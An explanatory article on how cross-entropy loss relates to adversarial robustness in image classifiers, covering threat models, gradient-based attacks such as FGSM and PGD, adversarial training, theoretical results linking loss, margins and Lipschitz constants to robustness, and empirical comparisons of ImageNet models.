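# Cross-Entropy Loss and Adversarial Robustness: What a Lower Loss Shows and What It Does Not

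## What do loss, confidence and adversarial robustness each measure?

Cross-entropy loss is a score for predicted probabilities that gets lower as a model puts more probability on the right answers. Most image classifiers and language models learn by minimising it. Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep answering correctly when somebody deliberately alters the input to make it fail. A model with a lower loss is sometimes also harder to attack, but not always. "The loss" can mean the loss on ordinary inputs, on the worst inputs an attacker could submit, or on the inputs that a particular attack program found, and these values can differ widely for the same model.

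Most of the theory was developed for image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes, and the definitions are easiest to learn with them. A language model uses the same loss. Its classes are the tokens (words or word fragments) in its vocabulary, and the correct class is the token that actually came next.

### From scores to loss

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. With z(k) for the logit of class k, the probability of that class is

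p(k) = exp(z(k)) / Σⱼ exp(z(j))

where the sum runs over all the classes. A chapter of an open textbook, Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression*, works this through for a tiny classifier that knows only cats, chickens and dogs. On one picture its logits are 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3. The exponentials are 2.72, 9.03 and 1.35, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10.

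The cross-entropy loss on a picture x with correct class y is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to y:

L(x, y) = −ln p(y)

The loss is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. A correct-class probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01 nats, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.1 gives 2.30. In the textbook's example, the loss is 0.37 nats if the picture shows a chicken and 2.30 if it shows a dog. The loss grows without limit as the probability of the correct class approaches zero, so one confident mistake can outweigh many good predictions in an average. Statisticians call this quantity negative log-likelihood. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) cites the standard result that its expected value is lowest exactly when the model's probabilities match the true ones, so it measures the quality of those probabilities rather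 than the number of errors.

Two other numbers come out of the same logits. Confidence is the probability that the model gives to the answer it picks, right or wrong, which is 0.69 here whatever the picture shows. The logit margin does depend on the truth:

m(x, y) = z(y) − the highest logit among the other classes

If the correct label is chicken, the margin is 2.2 − 1.0 = 1.2, and if it is dog, the margin is 0.3 − 2.2 = −1.9. A negative margin means the model is wrong.

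Only the sign of the margin decides whether an answer is right, but the loss also depends on the margin's size. With two classes, the loss is ln(1 + exp(−m)), where m is the margin, and it keeps falling as m rises above zero. Multiplying all three logits of the chicken picture by ten lowers the loss from 0.37 nats to about 0.000006 without changing the answer. Dive into Deep Learning points out that if a model already classifies its whole training set correctly, scaling up its weights can bring the training loss towards zero without moving the boundary between the classes.

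### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model give a wrong output, usually by slightly changing an ordinary input. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took images that a trained network classified correctly and used an optimiser to search for tiny changes that would make the network misclassify them. It found one for every sample they tried, on every network they studied, and the altered images were hard to tell from the originals.

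Random noise lowers accuracy far less than tailored changes do. Szegedy and colleagues tested both on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Tailored changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hard for people to read, but about half of the answers were still correct.

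Measuring robustness requires a threat model, which defines "small" and "on purpose" by stating what the attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides a threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal may be any wrong answer or a particular one. A malware author, for example, wants the detector to classify a malicious file as harmless, not the reverse. The usual assumption about knowledge is white-box access, meaning that the attacker has complete knowledge of the model and its parameters. The reasoning comes from cryptography, where designers assume that the method will eventually leak and rely only on keys they can replace. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds that full access permits the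 strongest attacks, and so the most accurate measurement of a defence.

For capabilities, the common setting with images is that no pixel may change by more than 8/255. Computers store each colour value of a pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may move every value up or down by at most eight levels, about 3% of the range. In symbols, the set of permitted changes is

S = { δ : ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255 }

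where δ is the change to the image and ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single value in it.

A robustness figure applies only to the threat model under which it was measured. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, makes this point about the attack success rate, the share of attempted inputs on which an attack causes the intended failure. Rates from different threat models are not comparable, because a planted backdoor that triggers one chosen action poses a different risk from a sticker that only degrades performance.

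The 8/255 rule is a convention that assumes a change this small never alters what the picture shows. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, checked this with a small group of people on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. They estimated that the original label no longer fitted roughly 10% of the attacked images. Real attackers also don't restrict themselves to faint changes in pixels. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that a model that fails under this narrow rule will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones. The rule is therefore much better for finding weaknesses than for showing that a model is robust.

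### Four quantities, and one picture

Clean loss is the cross-entropy loss on ordinary, unattacked inputs. Writing E for the average over examples,

clean loss = E [ L(x, y) ]

Worst-case loss is the average of the highest loss reachable within the threat model:

worst-case loss = E [ max over δ in S of L(x + δ, y) ]

The maximum sits inside the average, so the attacker picks a new change for each picture after seeing it. Averaging over random changes would be easy, but the definition uses the worst change, which is rare, so nobody can usually compute the number. A CIFAR-10 image holds 3,072 colour values, each of which may take up to 17 levels under the 8/255 rule, so the count of permitted versions of a single image can have more than 3,700 digits.

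What people compute instead is attack loss, the loss on the inputs that one particular attack found. If δ* is the change that the attack settles on for a given picture,

attack loss = E [ L(x + δ*, y) ]

Since δ* is one of the permitted changes, attack loss can never exceed worst-case loss.

Robust accuracy drops the loss altogether and counts answers:

robust accuracy = share of examples with m(x + δ, y) > 0 for every δ in S

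There are also too many perturbations δ to check every one, so in practice robust accuracy is measured with an attack. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines it as the percentage of points for which the attack could not find an adversarial example. A weak attack therefore always errs in the model's favour, giving a loss that is too low and a robust accuracy that is too high. Attack success rate counts the attack's successes instead. If a classifier gets 90% of ordinary pictures right and an attack breaks half of those, robust accuracy under that attack is 45%.

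The chicken picture shows how the four measures can give different results. The top row of the table below is the textbook's example, and the other rows use made-up logits for altered versions of the same picture.

| Version of the picture | Logits (cat, chicken, dog) | Probability of chicken | Loss (nats) | Margin | Answer and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 1.0, 2.2, 0.3 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 1.2 | chicken, 0.69 |
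| Found by a weak attack | 1.5, 1.9, 0.4 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.4 | chicken, 0.53 |
| Found by a stronger attack | 1.9, 1.6, 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.99 | −0.3 | cat, 0.50 |
| Worst permitted version | 2.4, 1.2, 0.5 | 0.21 | 1.57 | −1.2 | cat, 0.69 |

Before averaging, this picture adds 0.37 to the clean loss and 1.57 to the worst-case loss. It adds 0.64 to the attack loss under the weaker attack and 0.99 under the stronger one. It should count as a failure in the robust accuracy, but a tester who ran only the weak attack would record it as correctly classified. The model is as confident in the bottom row, where it wrongly predicts a cat, as in the top row, where its prediction is correct.

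### How attacks search, and how training uses them

There are too many permitted changes to try them all, so most white-box attacks follow the gradient. Ordinary training calculates how the loss would change with each weight, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss. An attack keeps the weights fixed and uses the same kind of calculation on the pixels, changing them to raise the loss.

The simplest version takes one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, called it the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

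x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

Here ∇ₓ L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and ε is the most that any pixel may change, such as 8/255. FGSM changes every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m̄, these changes add up and can shift the score by ε · m̄ · n. With several thousand inputs, that shift can be large even when each change is too small to see. For logistic regression, a simple two-class model, FGSM finds the permitted change that raises the loss most. One such model, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, had an error rate of 1.6% on the original images and 99% after FGSM with ε = 0.25.

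In a deep network the loss curves as the pixels move, and one big step can overshoot or head off in a poor direction. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient each time. It starts from a random permitted change and repeats

δ ← project onto S [ δ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(x + δ, y)) ]

where α is the step size. The projection trims any pixel that has strayed beyond its allowance back to the limit. (The name says descent because the procedure descends on the negative of the loss.) Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD the standard tool. Their results for a single CIFAR-10 network show how much the choice of attack matters: it was right on 87.3% of ordinary images, 56.1% after FGSM, 50.0% after seven steps of PGD and 45.8% after twenty. The network and the 8/255 limit were the same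 under all three attacks. Only the searching got better.

That network had already gone through adversarial training, which means training a model on attacked versions of its training examples. With θ for the model's weights, the objective is

minimise over θ: E [ max over δ in S of L(θ; x + δ, y) ]

The attack carries out the inner maximisation, and training carries out the outer minimisation. For each batch of pictures, the trainer runs an attack against the current weights, then takes an ordinary training step on the altered pictures. Goodfellow and colleagues used an earlier form of this, with an even mix of clean loss and loss on FGSM examples, and cut a digit classifier's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues used PGD in the training loop instead. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a ten-step attack makes each training iteration take nine times as much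 computing time as a normal one. Although the formula contains the worst-case loss, the trainer computes only the attack loss and adjusts the weights to reduce it.

### Three gaps

Between a low loss and a model that withstands attack there are three separate places where the inference can break.

Clean loss and worst-case loss can differ widely because ordinary training lowers the loss on the training examples but does not directly lower it on nearby altered versions. Mądry and colleagues trained a digit classifier in the normal way, and it reached 99.2% accuracy on ordinary test images but 6.4% after an FGSM attack. A small worst-case loss, if it could be measured, would come close to establishing that a model is robust. A model that misclassifies an input gives the correct class a probability of at most one half, so its loss on that input is at least ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The share of images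 that any permitted attack can break is therefore at most the worst-case loss divided by 0.69, and a worst-case loss of 0.07 nats would cap that share at about a tenth.

The attack loss can also be lower than the worst-case loss. The attack may have taken too few steps, or the model may show gradient masking, meaning that its gradients do not lead an attack to adversarial inputs that exist nearby. There is some evidence that the gap can be small. When Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. As they noted, this does not rule out isolated peaks that gradient methods miss, and the result covers only the networks they tested. Doubts like these led to AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks with fixed settings.

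The remaining gap is between loss, even on attacked inputs, and failures. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, worked here with ten classes. Suppose an attacker can reach two altered versions of a picture. On version A, the model gives the correct class 0.11 and no other class more than 0.10, so its answer is right even though the loss is 2.21 nats. On version B, it gives the correct class 0.49 and a rival 0.51, so its answer is wrong even though the loss is only 0.71 nats. An attack that maximises cross-entropy will choose A and miss the error on B. Robey and colleagues propose that the attack target the margin instead.

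Because attack loss is averaged over pictures, a model with a lower loss can still fail more often. A model that gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 on nine attacked pictures and 0.01 on the tenth has an attack loss of 0.47 nats and misclassifies one picture. Another model that gives the correct class a probability of 0.55 on all ten has a higher loss, 0.60 nats, but classifies every picture correctly.

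## Does a low loss on ordinary inputs limit what an attacker can do?

A low loss on ordinary inputs does not by itself limit what an attacker can do. This clean loss depends only on the model's outputs at ordinary inputs, and an attacker submits other inputs. Clean loss does not determine how fast the outputs change between the two. Arithmetic on very small classifiers shows that clean loss can fall a long way while robustness stays the same or collapses.

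### Rescaling the weights

In a two-class linear classifier, the logit margin on an input is a weighted sum of its features plus a constant. If the margin on some input is 2, the loss is ln(1 + e⁻²) = 0.127 nats. Multiplying the weights and the constant by 5 raises the margin to 10 and cuts the loss by a factor of about 2,800, to 0.00005 nats. Like any such scaling, this doesn't move the decision boundary, where the margin is zero.

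Suppose too that the attacker can shift the original margin by up to 3. The worst-case margin is then 2 − 3 = −1, so the model gets the answer wrong with a loss of 1.31. In the rescaled model, the same change to the input shifts the margin by 15, to −5, which gives a loss of 5.01. Rescaling therefore lowers the clean loss and raises the worst-case loss, while the attacker still succeeds on exactly the same inputs with the same changes.

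Rescaling lowers the worst-case loss on any input that the attacker can't make the model misclassify. The table below shows the effect of rescaling on ten inputs. Nine have an original margin of 5 and one has an original margin of 2, and the attacker can shift the original margin by 3.

| Weights multiplied by | Clean loss (nats) | Worst-case loss (nats) | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.019 | 0.246 | 90% |
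| 2 | 0.0019 | 0.229 | 90% |
| 5 | 0.000005 | 0.501 | 90% |

Ordinary training does a lot of this rescaling by itself. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, restate a theorem by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky about networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. It applies when multiplying all the weights by a constant simply multiplies the output by some power of that constant. Suppose gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, trains such a network on n examples and the logistic loss drops below 1/n. From there the loss goes on to zero, the weights grow without limit, and their direction settles. Only the direction decides which inputs get which answer. So once it has nearly settled, almost all of the further fall in training loss comes from larger weights. (Large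 margins can also shrink the gradients that an attack follows, which is a separate problem about measurement.)

### A lower loss with much less robustness

Rescaling leaves robustness unchanged. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues built a task in which the model with the lower loss is far easier to attack.

Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal chance. Feature A equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. This version also has 900 weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0.1·y and variance 1. A weak feature is nearly useless on its own because its sign matches the label only 54% of the time. The attacker may shift every feature by up to 0.2, which is twice the size of the weak features' mean but small compared with A.

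One model uses A alone and gives a probability of 0.95 to whichever label A indicates. Its loss is

−0.95 · ln 0.95 − 0.05 · ln 0.05 = 0.049 + 0.150 ≈ 0.20 nats

The attacker can lower A from 1 to 0.8, which doesn't change its sign, so robust accuracy is 95%, the same as ordinary accuracy.

Another model ignores A and pools the weak features. By Bayes' rule, a weak feature with value x adds 0.2·x to the logarithm of the odds in favour of +1. The margin is the sum of 900 such terms, with the sign flipped when the label is −1:

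- mean margin = 0.2 × 900 × 0.1 = 18
- standard deviation = 0.2 × √900 = 6

The model makes a mistake only when the margin is at least three standard deviations below its mean, which happens on 0.13% of examples. Averaging ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ) over this bell curve gives a loss of about 0.004 nats, a fiftieth of the other model's.

Then the attacker shifts every weak feature by 0.2 against the label. This lowers the margin by 0.2 × 900 × 0.2 = 36, so its mean falls from 18 to −18 while the standard deviation stays at 6. The model is right only when the margin is more than three standard deviations above its mean, so robust accuracy is 0.13%.

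Adding A back doesn't help. The model that combines all 901 features predicts the true probabilities, so no model can reach a lower clean loss on this task. The attacker can still make it misclassify more than 99% of examples.

| Model uses | Clean loss (nats) | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A only | 0.20 | 95% | 95% |
| 900 weak features | 0.004 | 99.87% | 0.13% |
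| All 901 features | 0.0015 | 99.95% | 0.4% |

Tsipras and colleagues prove that on this kind of data any classifier, not just these three models, has a robust accuracy of at most e · q/(1 − q), where e is its error rate on ordinary inputs and q is the reliability of feature A. With q = 0.95, the cap is 19 times the error rate, so a classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary inputs can't exceed 19% robust accuracy, and one that is 96% accurate can't exceed 76%.

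Suppose the attacker leaves A unchanged and shifts the weak features of a +1 example so that they follow exactly the distribution for a −1 example. If A is correctly +1, the attacked example is indistinguishable from an ordinary −1 example on which A is wrong. Such ordinary examples make up 5% of the data, so a classifier with a 1% error rate can get at most a fifth of them wrong and must answer −1 on at least four fifths. It gives the same answers on the attacked examples, where −1 is wrong, so its accuracy under attack is at most 0.95 × 20% = 19%.

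More data wouldn't change this result, since the calculation already assumes full knowledge of the distribution. But the task was constructed so that no model can be both very accurate and robust, and real tasks may not be like that, because people seem to manage both. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score below the best models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use brittle features that people ignore. They also found a similar pattern in linear classifiers for handwritten digits. Ordinary training put weight even on features that were only weakly correlated with the label. Training only on the better-correlated features gave a robust classifier without any adversarial training, and adding each further group of weak features improved accuracy but reduced robustness.

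So the construction proves that a low loss on clean inputs does not guarantee robustness, and it provides some evidence that the same mechanism operates in a simple real case. It doesn't show how often a lower loss goes with less robustness in practice.

### What an average leaves out

A low average loss can leave a model open to attack even if the attacker makes no small changes to inputs. Losses are never negative, so if the mean loss is 0.01 nats, at most 0.01/5 = 0.2% of inputs can have a loss of 5 nats or more, which means the model gives the correct answer a probability below 0.7%. That failure rate may be tolerable in ordinary use, but it allows up to 2,000 badly wrong answers in a million inputs, and an attacker who is free to choose inputs can search for those failures and submit only them. The average doesn't rule this out because it weights each input by how often it comes up,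 and an attacker has no reason to choose inputs at those frequencies.

Clean loss is an average over the data distribution, so a model can do anything on inputs that the distribution never produces without changing its clean loss. This applies to small changes to ordinary inputs as well as to strange inputs, because a photograph with carefully chosen pixel changes is usually not a picture that any camera would have taken.

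Two points in a plane are enough to show how training can leave a weakness there. Put a positive example at (11, 1) and a negative one at (9, 1). The obvious boundary is the vertical line halfway between them, which lies at a distance of 1 from each. Gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss of a linear classifier settles in the direction of a different solution, with the score

x₁ − 5·x₂ − 5

This gives +1 on the positive example and −1 on the negative one, as it should. But the boundary is now slanted and lies only 1/√26 ≈ 0.20 from each point. The second coordinate equals 1 in all the data, so a weight on it has the same effect on the training loss as a constant. Gradient descent keeps the combined size of the weights and the constant as small as it can for a given margin, so it divides the required offset of −10 equally between the second weight and the constant. This split doesn't raise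 the training loss, but it helps an attacker who can move the second coordinate.

Nar, Ocal and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Entropy Loss and Low-Rank Features Have Responsibility for Adversarial Examples*, proved the general version. Suppose a flat surface can separate the two classes, and that all the training points share fixed values Δ₁, Δ₂, … along some directions. Let γ be the largest distance from the boundary to the nearest training point that any linear classifier could achieve. Then cross-entropy training achieves at most

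1 / √( 1/γ² + B² · (Δ₁² + Δ₂² + …) )

where B is the learned constant, on a scale where the closest scores of opposite classes differ by 2. In the two-point example γ = 1, B = −5 and Δ₁ = 1, which gives 1/√26 again. The more directions in which the data don't vary, the more terms the sum can have. Shifting the same set of points further from the origin can also shrink the distance, although nothing about the classification problem has changed.

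### Why training may end at fragile models

The theorem matters for a neural network only if data inside the network resembles the flat data the theorem describes. Nar and colleagues applied it to the last hidden layer, whose outputs feed a linear classifier. They trained a four-layer network to tell two CIFAR-10 classes apart. The last hidden layer had 84 dimensions, but after training by gradient descent with momentum, its outputs for the training images occupied only two. With two other common training methods, about 20 dimensions held almost all of the variation.

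The boundary's distance from the data in pixels also depends on how strongly the earlier layers amplify or shrink a change in the input, so a boundary close to the data in the last hidden layer may not be close in pixels. Nar and colleagues tested a version of cross-entropy computed on differences between examples of opposite classes, which provably gives the largest possible distance for linear classifiers. In a deep network, it failed to keep the boundary far from the images, and they suggest this is partly because it doesn't limit amplification by the earlier layers. A network trained with a squared loss on the same differences was much more robust to PGD attacks. Their theorem therefore shows a flaw in how cross-entropy trains linear classifiers, but only suggests a cause of adversarial examples in deep networks.

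Frei and colleagues studied a whole two-layer network on data for which a robust solution exists, so the main objection to the task of Tsipras and colleagues does not apply. The data form k tight clusters in d dimensions, and each cluster has one label. The cluster centres all lie at distance √d from the origin, in nearly perpendicular directions, so the clusters are far apart.

A simple robust network for these data has one ReLU unit per cluster. Each unit points at its cluster's centre and has a threshold high enough that it is active only for that cluster. Near any example only one unit is active, so only movement along that cluster's direction affects the output. Frei and colleagues prove that changing this network's prediction takes a perturbation larger than √d/8.

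Training finds a different network from the robust one. Once the logistic loss drops below 1/n, gradient flow tends toward a network that, with high probability, classifies new examples correctly. Yet if each label has a substantial share of the clusters, a perturbation of order √(d/k) changes this network's output on nearly all inputs. As the number of clusters k grows, the size of that perturbation becomes a vanishing fraction of what the robust network withstands. Near every example, the trained network responds to all k cluster directions, so an attacker can make a small change along each one and the effects add up. The same perturbation, with its sign flipped where needed, works on almost every input and on every network that gradient flow might reach from the same data.

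Frei and colleagues explain this with a linear model that adds up the directions of all the centres with equal weight. With d = 10,000 and 25 exactly perpendicular centres, neighbouring centres are 141 apart. A classifier that picked the nearest centre would tolerate any movement of up to about 70. The linear model also classifies every centre correctly, but a movement of 20 is enough to change its answer.

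This tendency of a training procedure to pick one kind of solution when many fit the data is called its implicit bias. The result holds for networks of any width, but only under idealised conditions: two layers, clusters that are few enough and close enough to perpendicular, a large d, infinitely small training steps, and perturbations measured by Euclidean length. An earlier proof by Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir covered only attacks on the training examples, whereas this one covers new inputs. *Feature Averaging* (2024) extends the explanation, arguing that gradient descent tends to merge many localised features, each fairly robust and meaningful on its own, into a single feature that separates the classes well but that an attacker can easily shift.

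### Fitting noise with too few parameters

A different line of theory concerns the training loss and the size of the model, regardless of how the model was trained. It measures smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of the change in a function's output to the change in its input over all pairs of inputs. If the constant is 10, moving the input by 0.1 changes the output by at most 1.

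Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a lower limit on this constant. Take n training examples in d dimensions and a model f with p parameters. Let σ² be the noise level, meaning the part of the variation in the labels that the inputs can't explain. If the average squared error on the training set is at most σ² − ε, then with high probability

Lipschitz constant of f ≥ (ε/σ) · √(nd/p)

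up to constants and logarithmic factors. A model that fits below the noise level has therefore memorised some of the noise, and it can only do that smoothly if p is around nd. About n parameters are enough to fit n examples. Fitting them smoothly takes d times as many.

The proof starts with a single function with Lipschitz constant L and random labels of +1 and −1. In high dimensions, under the assumption explained below, a smooth function takes nearly the same value almost everywhere. It can't be near +1 on many inputs and near −1 on many others, so at least one of these regions has a probability of roughly exp(−d/L²) or less. If both labels occur often, the chance that the function fits all n random examples is about exp(−nd/L²). With N candidate functions, the chance that any of them fits is at most N times that. A model with p parameters of limited size amounts to about eᵖ distinguishable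 functions, ignoring logarithmic factors. A fit is therefore likely only if p is at least nd/L², which rearranges to the bound.

MNIST has n = 60,000 training images with d = 784 pixels, so nd is about 47 million. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a model with 470,000 parameters that fits below the noise must have a Lipschitz constant of at least 10, and this minimum doesn't fall to 1 until the model has 47 million parameters. Bubeck and Sellke compared their law with the digit classifiers of Mądry and colleagues, whose robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached roughly 95% at 3 million. Since the images vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways, they used an effective dimension of 15 to 150, which gives a prediction of 1 to 10 million parameters. The comparison is highly speculative, as they say, because the theorem relates training error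 to Euclidean smoothness, while the experiments measured robust accuracy on test images when an attacker could change each pixel by only a limited amount.

The law's warning applies to a low *training* loss. No model can have an expected loss on new inputs below the noise level, because that level is by definition the best possible. For a model that uses only feature A, the noise level is 0.20 nats. If such a model had a training loss of 0.10, the cause would be either a lucky sample or memorisation.

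Bubeck and Sellke proved their law of robustness for squared error. Their extension to other losses requires both the loss and its slope to be bounded, and for cross-entropy neither is. Das, Batra and Srivastava (2024), in *A direct proof of a unified law of robustness*, extended the law to cross-entropy under two conditions: every class must have some minimum true probability at every input, and the model's own probabilities must stay away from zero. The limit then applies to the Lipschitz constant of the predicted probabilities and is weaker by a factor of the number of classes. The first condition excludes any input whose class is certain, which arguably includes most photographs.

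The assumption about smooth functions in high dimensions is called isoperimetry. It holds for normal distributions and for uniform distributions on spheres and cubes, but nobody knows how well it describes pictures. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) drops the assumption and obtains a limit of order √(n/p), without the d, for data within a bounded region. For the MNIST model above with 470,000 parameters, that is about 0.36 instead of 10, which is no real restriction. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) keeps the full √(nd/p) under a weaker form of the assumption, provided that the model isn't too large relative to the data. It also extends the law to training examples that depend on one another in sequence.

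The proof also requires weights of limited size. Without that limit, a single parameter can encode an enormous list of functions, and Bubeck and Sellke used this to construct a three-layer network that violates the law. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves that the law holds, up to one logarithmic factor, for two-layer networks with ReLU or other piecewise-linear units, however large their weights are.

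A model with a large Lipschitz constant isn't necessarily fragile at the inputs that matter. The constant is a maximum over all pairs of inputs, so one steep spot far from any data is enough to make it large. Bubeck and Sellke acknowledge that a function can fit noisy data while its average squared slope is exponentially small. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers, whose answers jump from one class to another, so smoothness in the Lipschitz sense doesn't apply. It instead bounds the distance to the decision boundary, which is closer to what matters to an attacker. As Peter summarises the result, a classifier that fits n examples perfectly, from a finite collection of about eᵖ candidates with p at least n, has an expected distance to its decision boundary of at most order p/(n√d). Keeping typical inputs a fixed distance from the boundary therefore requires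 p to be at least about n√d, which is much less than nd but far more than n.

These statements all describe what a robust model must have. They don't guarantee that a large model will be robust, and there are known cases where it isn't. Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues in which networks with random, untrained first-layer features stay fragile at every size, at least by their measure of sensitivity. The result of Frei and colleagues also holds for networks of any width.

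### The premise that repairs the inference

In each of these failures, nothing limits how fast the margin can change. Suppose the model has margin m > 0 on an input, and a perturbation of size r can change the margin by at most L·r. The margin after the perturbation is then at least m − L·r, which is positive when r < m/L. So no perturbation smaller than m/L can change the answer, whichever attack produced it. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) used this relationship to calculate guarantees for large networks.

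L here limits how fast the margin can change. Researchers more often know the limit for the logits. The margin is the difference between two logits, so it can change faster than either one. If L is the limit for the logits, the guaranteed radius under ordinary Euclidean distance is m/(√2·L), which is the form used in *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of ten years of such networks. If the rule limits the change to each pixel separately, the radius is m/(2L), because the correct logit may fall by L·r while a rival rises by as much. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) shows that nobody can improve on these radii knowing only the margin and L, since some function with the same margin and L fails exactly at the guaranteed radius.

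The ratio m/L explains the earlier examples. Multiplying the weights by 5 multiplies both m and L by 5, so m/L stays the same, as it should when the boundary doesn't move. In the task with 900 weak features, a change of size r in every feature shifts the pooled margin by up to 0.2 × 900 × r, so L is 180. A typical margin of 18 then gives a radius of 0.1, half the attacker's allowance. The model that uses only A has a margin of ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 when it is right. If its score is 2.94 times A, L is also 2.94 and the radius is 1. The model that uses the weak features has one-fiftieth the loss of the model that uses only A, but its typical radius is one-tenth as large.

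With L in hand, a low loss does limit the attacker. If the loss on an example is ℓ and below ln 2, the margin is at least −ln(eˡ − 1), for any number of classes. No change smaller than

−ln(eˡ − 1) / L

can then flip the answer. This extends to averages. With a mean clean loss of 0.01 nats, at least 90% of inputs have a loss below 0.1, which means a margin above 2.25. If the margin changes by at most 10 per unit of perturbation, all of those inputs withstand every change up to 0.225. That covers the inputs that the average describes and the space immediately around them. An attacker who can submit entirely different inputs is still outside the guarantee.

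A useful L is hard to get. For a deep network, the simple method is to work out the most that each layer can stretch a change and multiply these factors together. If each of ten layers can stretch a change threefold, the product is 59,049, and a margin of 10 guarantees a radius of less than 0.0002. The true L may be far smaller, but a guarantee can use a smaller value only if it has been proven. *Lipschitz Thinking* concludes that without a known and small constant, a large margin gives no information about robustness. Several certification methods therefore build a limit on L into the network's design. Even then, if training doesn't take the margin into account, the radius guaranteed may be close to zero.

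A robust model can have a large L. *Certified Robust Models with Slack Control and Large Lipschitz Constants* (2023) found that a large constant is compatible with robustness, and brings some gain in accuracy, as long as the model separates the data well. Suppose two examples of opposite classes lie a distance of 1 apart. The most robust classifier puts the boundary halfway, 0.5 from each. If L is 1, the margins can be at most 0.5 and the loss can't go below 0.47 nats. If L is 20, the margins can reach 10 and the loss can fall to 0.00005 nats, but the classifier is no more or less robust because the boundary is in the same place.

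## Are models with lower loss more robust in practice?

Few studies plot robustness against cross-entropy loss. Most rank models by accuracy, size, training compute or a general capability score, which weakens any conclusion about loss. In the existing comparisons, better models usually perform better on inputs that are difficult but not adversarial. The improvement doesn't reliably extend to inputs optimised to fool them, and on some tests they perform worse.

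Accuracy is the closest stand-in for cross-entropy loss. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a model's predicted probabilities and the true answers. Like cross-entropy, the Brier score depends on those probabilities. Across ordinary image classifiers, it ranked the models almost exactly as accuracy did, with a correlation of 98.5%. But cross-entropy, unlike the Brier score, has no upper limit, so a few very confident mistakes can give two equally accurate models very different losses. Rescaling a model's weights can also change its loss without changing its accuracy.

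Model size and training compute are rough proxies for loss, because a newer design often gets better results with fewer parameters or less training. They work best within a family of models that share a design and training data, where larger models generally reach a lower loss. A capability score combines many tests, most of which have little to do with the task under attack. Even loss per token isn't directly comparable between language models with different vocabularies, because they split the same text into different tokens.

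### Image classifiers

An early comparison suggested that gains in accuracy were reducing robustness. In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) tested 18 classifiers from 2012 to 2017, built for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The classifiers' accuracy on ordinary photographs ranged from 41.5% to 82.7%. For each one, Su and colleagues took photographs it classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would make an attack succeed.

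The more accurate the model, the smaller that change tended to be. Its size was roughly linear in the logarithm of the error rate, so cutting the error rate from 40% to 20% reduces robustness by about as much as cutting it from 20% to 10%.

All 18 models were fragile, though. The stronger attacks succeeded almost every time on almost every model, so the trend is in how small a change was needed to fool them. Under a fixed perturbation limit such as 8/255, robust accuracy would probably have been close to zero for all of them. The trend also had exceptions, such as MobileNet-0.50-160, a small network that was only 59.1% accurate but still among the easiest to attack.

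Architecture mattered more than size in these results. Networks from the same family had similar robustness, and within some families the deeper versions were slightly harder to attack when the attack was limited in how much it could change each pixel. Size can also be a poor guide to accuracy. Among the same 18 models, VGG-19, from 2014, has 144 million parameters and an accuracy of 71.1%, while Inception-v3, from 2015, has 24 million and reaches 78.0%.

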